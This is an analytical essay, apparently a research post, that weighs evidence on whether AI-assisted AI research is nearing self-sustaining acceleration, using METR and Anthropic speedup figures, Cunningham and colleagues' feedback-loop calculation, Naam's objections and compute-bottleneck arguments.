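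Weak research taste would have a similar effect. If AIs make it easy to test any idea but don't suggest better ones, a company will test more bad ideas. Anthropic reports having far more ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue. This could mean that it lacks chips or people who can tell which ideas are worth testing.

Finally, companies may need time to adapt. Employees had used the newest models for only weeks or months, and a research result takes time to reach a finished model. METR's estimate of 1.9 also covers the whole period since October 2025, and the AIs were much weaker at the start of it. If companies do need time to adapt, research would keep speeding up for a while even if the AIs stopped improving.

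### Getting more out of each chip

The 52-fold speedup in training code gives more support to the multipliers in AI 2027. If AIs make experiments run twice as fast, the effect is like doubling the chips the company has for them, and any ceiling on the research speedup doubles too. With a weight of 0.4 on compute and no ceiling, research would go about 1.3 times as fast.

A 52-fold gain is unlikely in practice. Anthropic says the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Companies have already spent years optimizing the code that costs them the most to run. The fair comparison is with a skilled person, who would take four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speedup on the same task.

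Cunningham and colleagues explain why such gains may run out. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. And if two steps both take compute, cutting one step's compute to almost nothing doesn't reduce the compute the other needs. They call the result a "growth spurt," in which AI progress accelerates until the easily improved parts no longer matter. They expect AIs to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as with faster code, and less with new model designs, where checking takes more.

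Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that this difference is real. The company gave a team of AI agents the open safety problem of how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The agents designed their own experiments and recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, compared with 23% for two researchers working for about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and spent about $18,000 on compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents did excellent research at small scale, where experiments need little compute, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

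### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Even with a speedup of 2, progress might not keep accelerating once staff and chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the companies are to such self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- **Returns to research.** They use 1, because both software efficiency and the inputs to research have grown about threefold a year.
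- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** They use 6.5. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in software efficiency does the same.
- **The effect of capability on research effort.** This is the unknown, expressed as the proportional rise in research effort for each additional point on the index.

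The third number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than 15%.

To see whether AI has been that useful, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown that AI made engineers faster. The two models are 16 points apart, and Anthropic's staff had since reported a 4-fold gain, which works out to ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.56.

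If algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, the AIs gain 6.5 points and raise research effort by a factor of about 1.8. But with returns of 1, the next improvement of the same size takes 2.7 times as much effort, so it takes about 1.5 times as long. Progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they note that labor is only part of what research needs. Both points would lower the 0.56. On the other hand, they use an old estimate of software progress, and Ho's newer guess of 10-fold a year would raise the returns to research to 2.1. The table shows how the result changes with these choices, taking the 4-fold gain at face value:

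| Weight of labor in research | Software progress of 3 times a year | Software progress of 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original calculation) | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Only one of the six values is above 1, and that one leaves out experiment compute. Given the data available in mid-2026, the calculation is therefore fairly good evidence that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining. It doesn't show how far away self-sustaining progress was. In a July note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

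The main weakness is that 9% is an average over 16 points. AIs save far more time when they can do nearly all of a job than when they can do a tenth of it, so the latest points were probably worth more than the first. If the whole 4-fold gain had come from the last 8 points, each would have been worth 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has been growing.

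The later surveys suggest the same. At 15% per point, productivity has to double every 4.5 points. Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model, so the self-reports would meet this condition if those models were less than 4.5 points apart. With a weight of 0.6 on labor, the gap would have to be less than 2.7 points. Any compute ceiling would eventually make the condition harder to meet.

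### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply 1.8 times. Uncertainty about compute alone can produce a difference this large. Giving labor a weight of a third lowers Cunningham and colleagues' result to 0.19, and the loop would then have to be about 5 times stronger.

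According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability speeds up research less, and that faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money. In a related argument, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before.

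Rising costs don't rule out AI labor replacing the spending. Companies have been buying more chips and hiring more people because those were the inputs available, and AI researchers may turn out to be a much cheaper one. But the rising costs do support the view that ideas are getting harder to find, and AI researchers would have to overcome that trend to produce an intelligence explosion.

Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. METR's report, two months later, is evidence against this, although the evidence is weaker for public models alone. His estimate of the loop's strength could still be right, because a weak loop can produce a temporary speedup. Stronger evidence against it would be progress that kept accelerating while research compute stayed on its old trend.

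Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AIs went very quickly from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems, partly by working with enormous persistence through a large stock of fairly easy discoveries. This is good reason to expect sudden improvement in AIs' research skills. But mathematicians can check a proof without training a large model, and the compute objection is about that training, so the comparison doesn't address it.

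Cotra takes the opposite view from Naam and notes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. That analysis would probably be more useful for judging AI 2027's multipliers than the speedup itself.

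### Observations that would settle more

The explanations for the small speedup predict different things inside a company:

| Main limit | Where work piles up | What more chips would do | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | Experiments that are ready to run | Speed up research at once | Cheaper or smaller experiments |
| Human review | Finished code and results | Little | AI reviewers that people trust |
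| Research taste | Results that lead nowhere | Allow more poor experiments | Better choice of experiments |
| Early adoption | No fixed place | Some good | Time, even with the same AIs |

The most useful figures would be how long experiments wait for chips, how many chips sit idle, and how much progress each experiment produces. A company could publish all three without explaining its methods. Growing waiting times while the chips were always busy would support the compute objection. If the company got more progress from each unit of experiment compute, AI 2027's argument about research taste would be more plausible.

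Faster doublings of software efficiency would be the most direct sign of an intelligence explosion, but their cause would be unclear if experiment compute was also growing faster. Separating the effect of better AIs from that of more compute would require a company whose chip supply stopped growing while its AIs kept improving. If software progress there kept accelerating for several doublings, that would be strong evidence against the claim that compute bottlenecks prevent an explosion. A randomized trial could provide the same evidence sooner.

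It would also help to know how often improvements that AIs find in small models also work in the largest ones. Anthropic's experiment on supervision is one discouraging case, but a single case isn't enough to estimate the rate.

Even a clear negative result would apply only to the AIs that companies have so far. Today's models add labor much as extra engineers would, and people still direct them. Later models might learn far more from each experiment than any person can, which would make the returns measured in 2026 a poor guide. Each generation that fails to start an intelligence explosion makes one somewhat less likely, but doesn't rule out that the next will start one. The longer an explosion takes to start, the more new chips will have arrived, and the less it will resemble the software-only takeoff in *AI 2027*.
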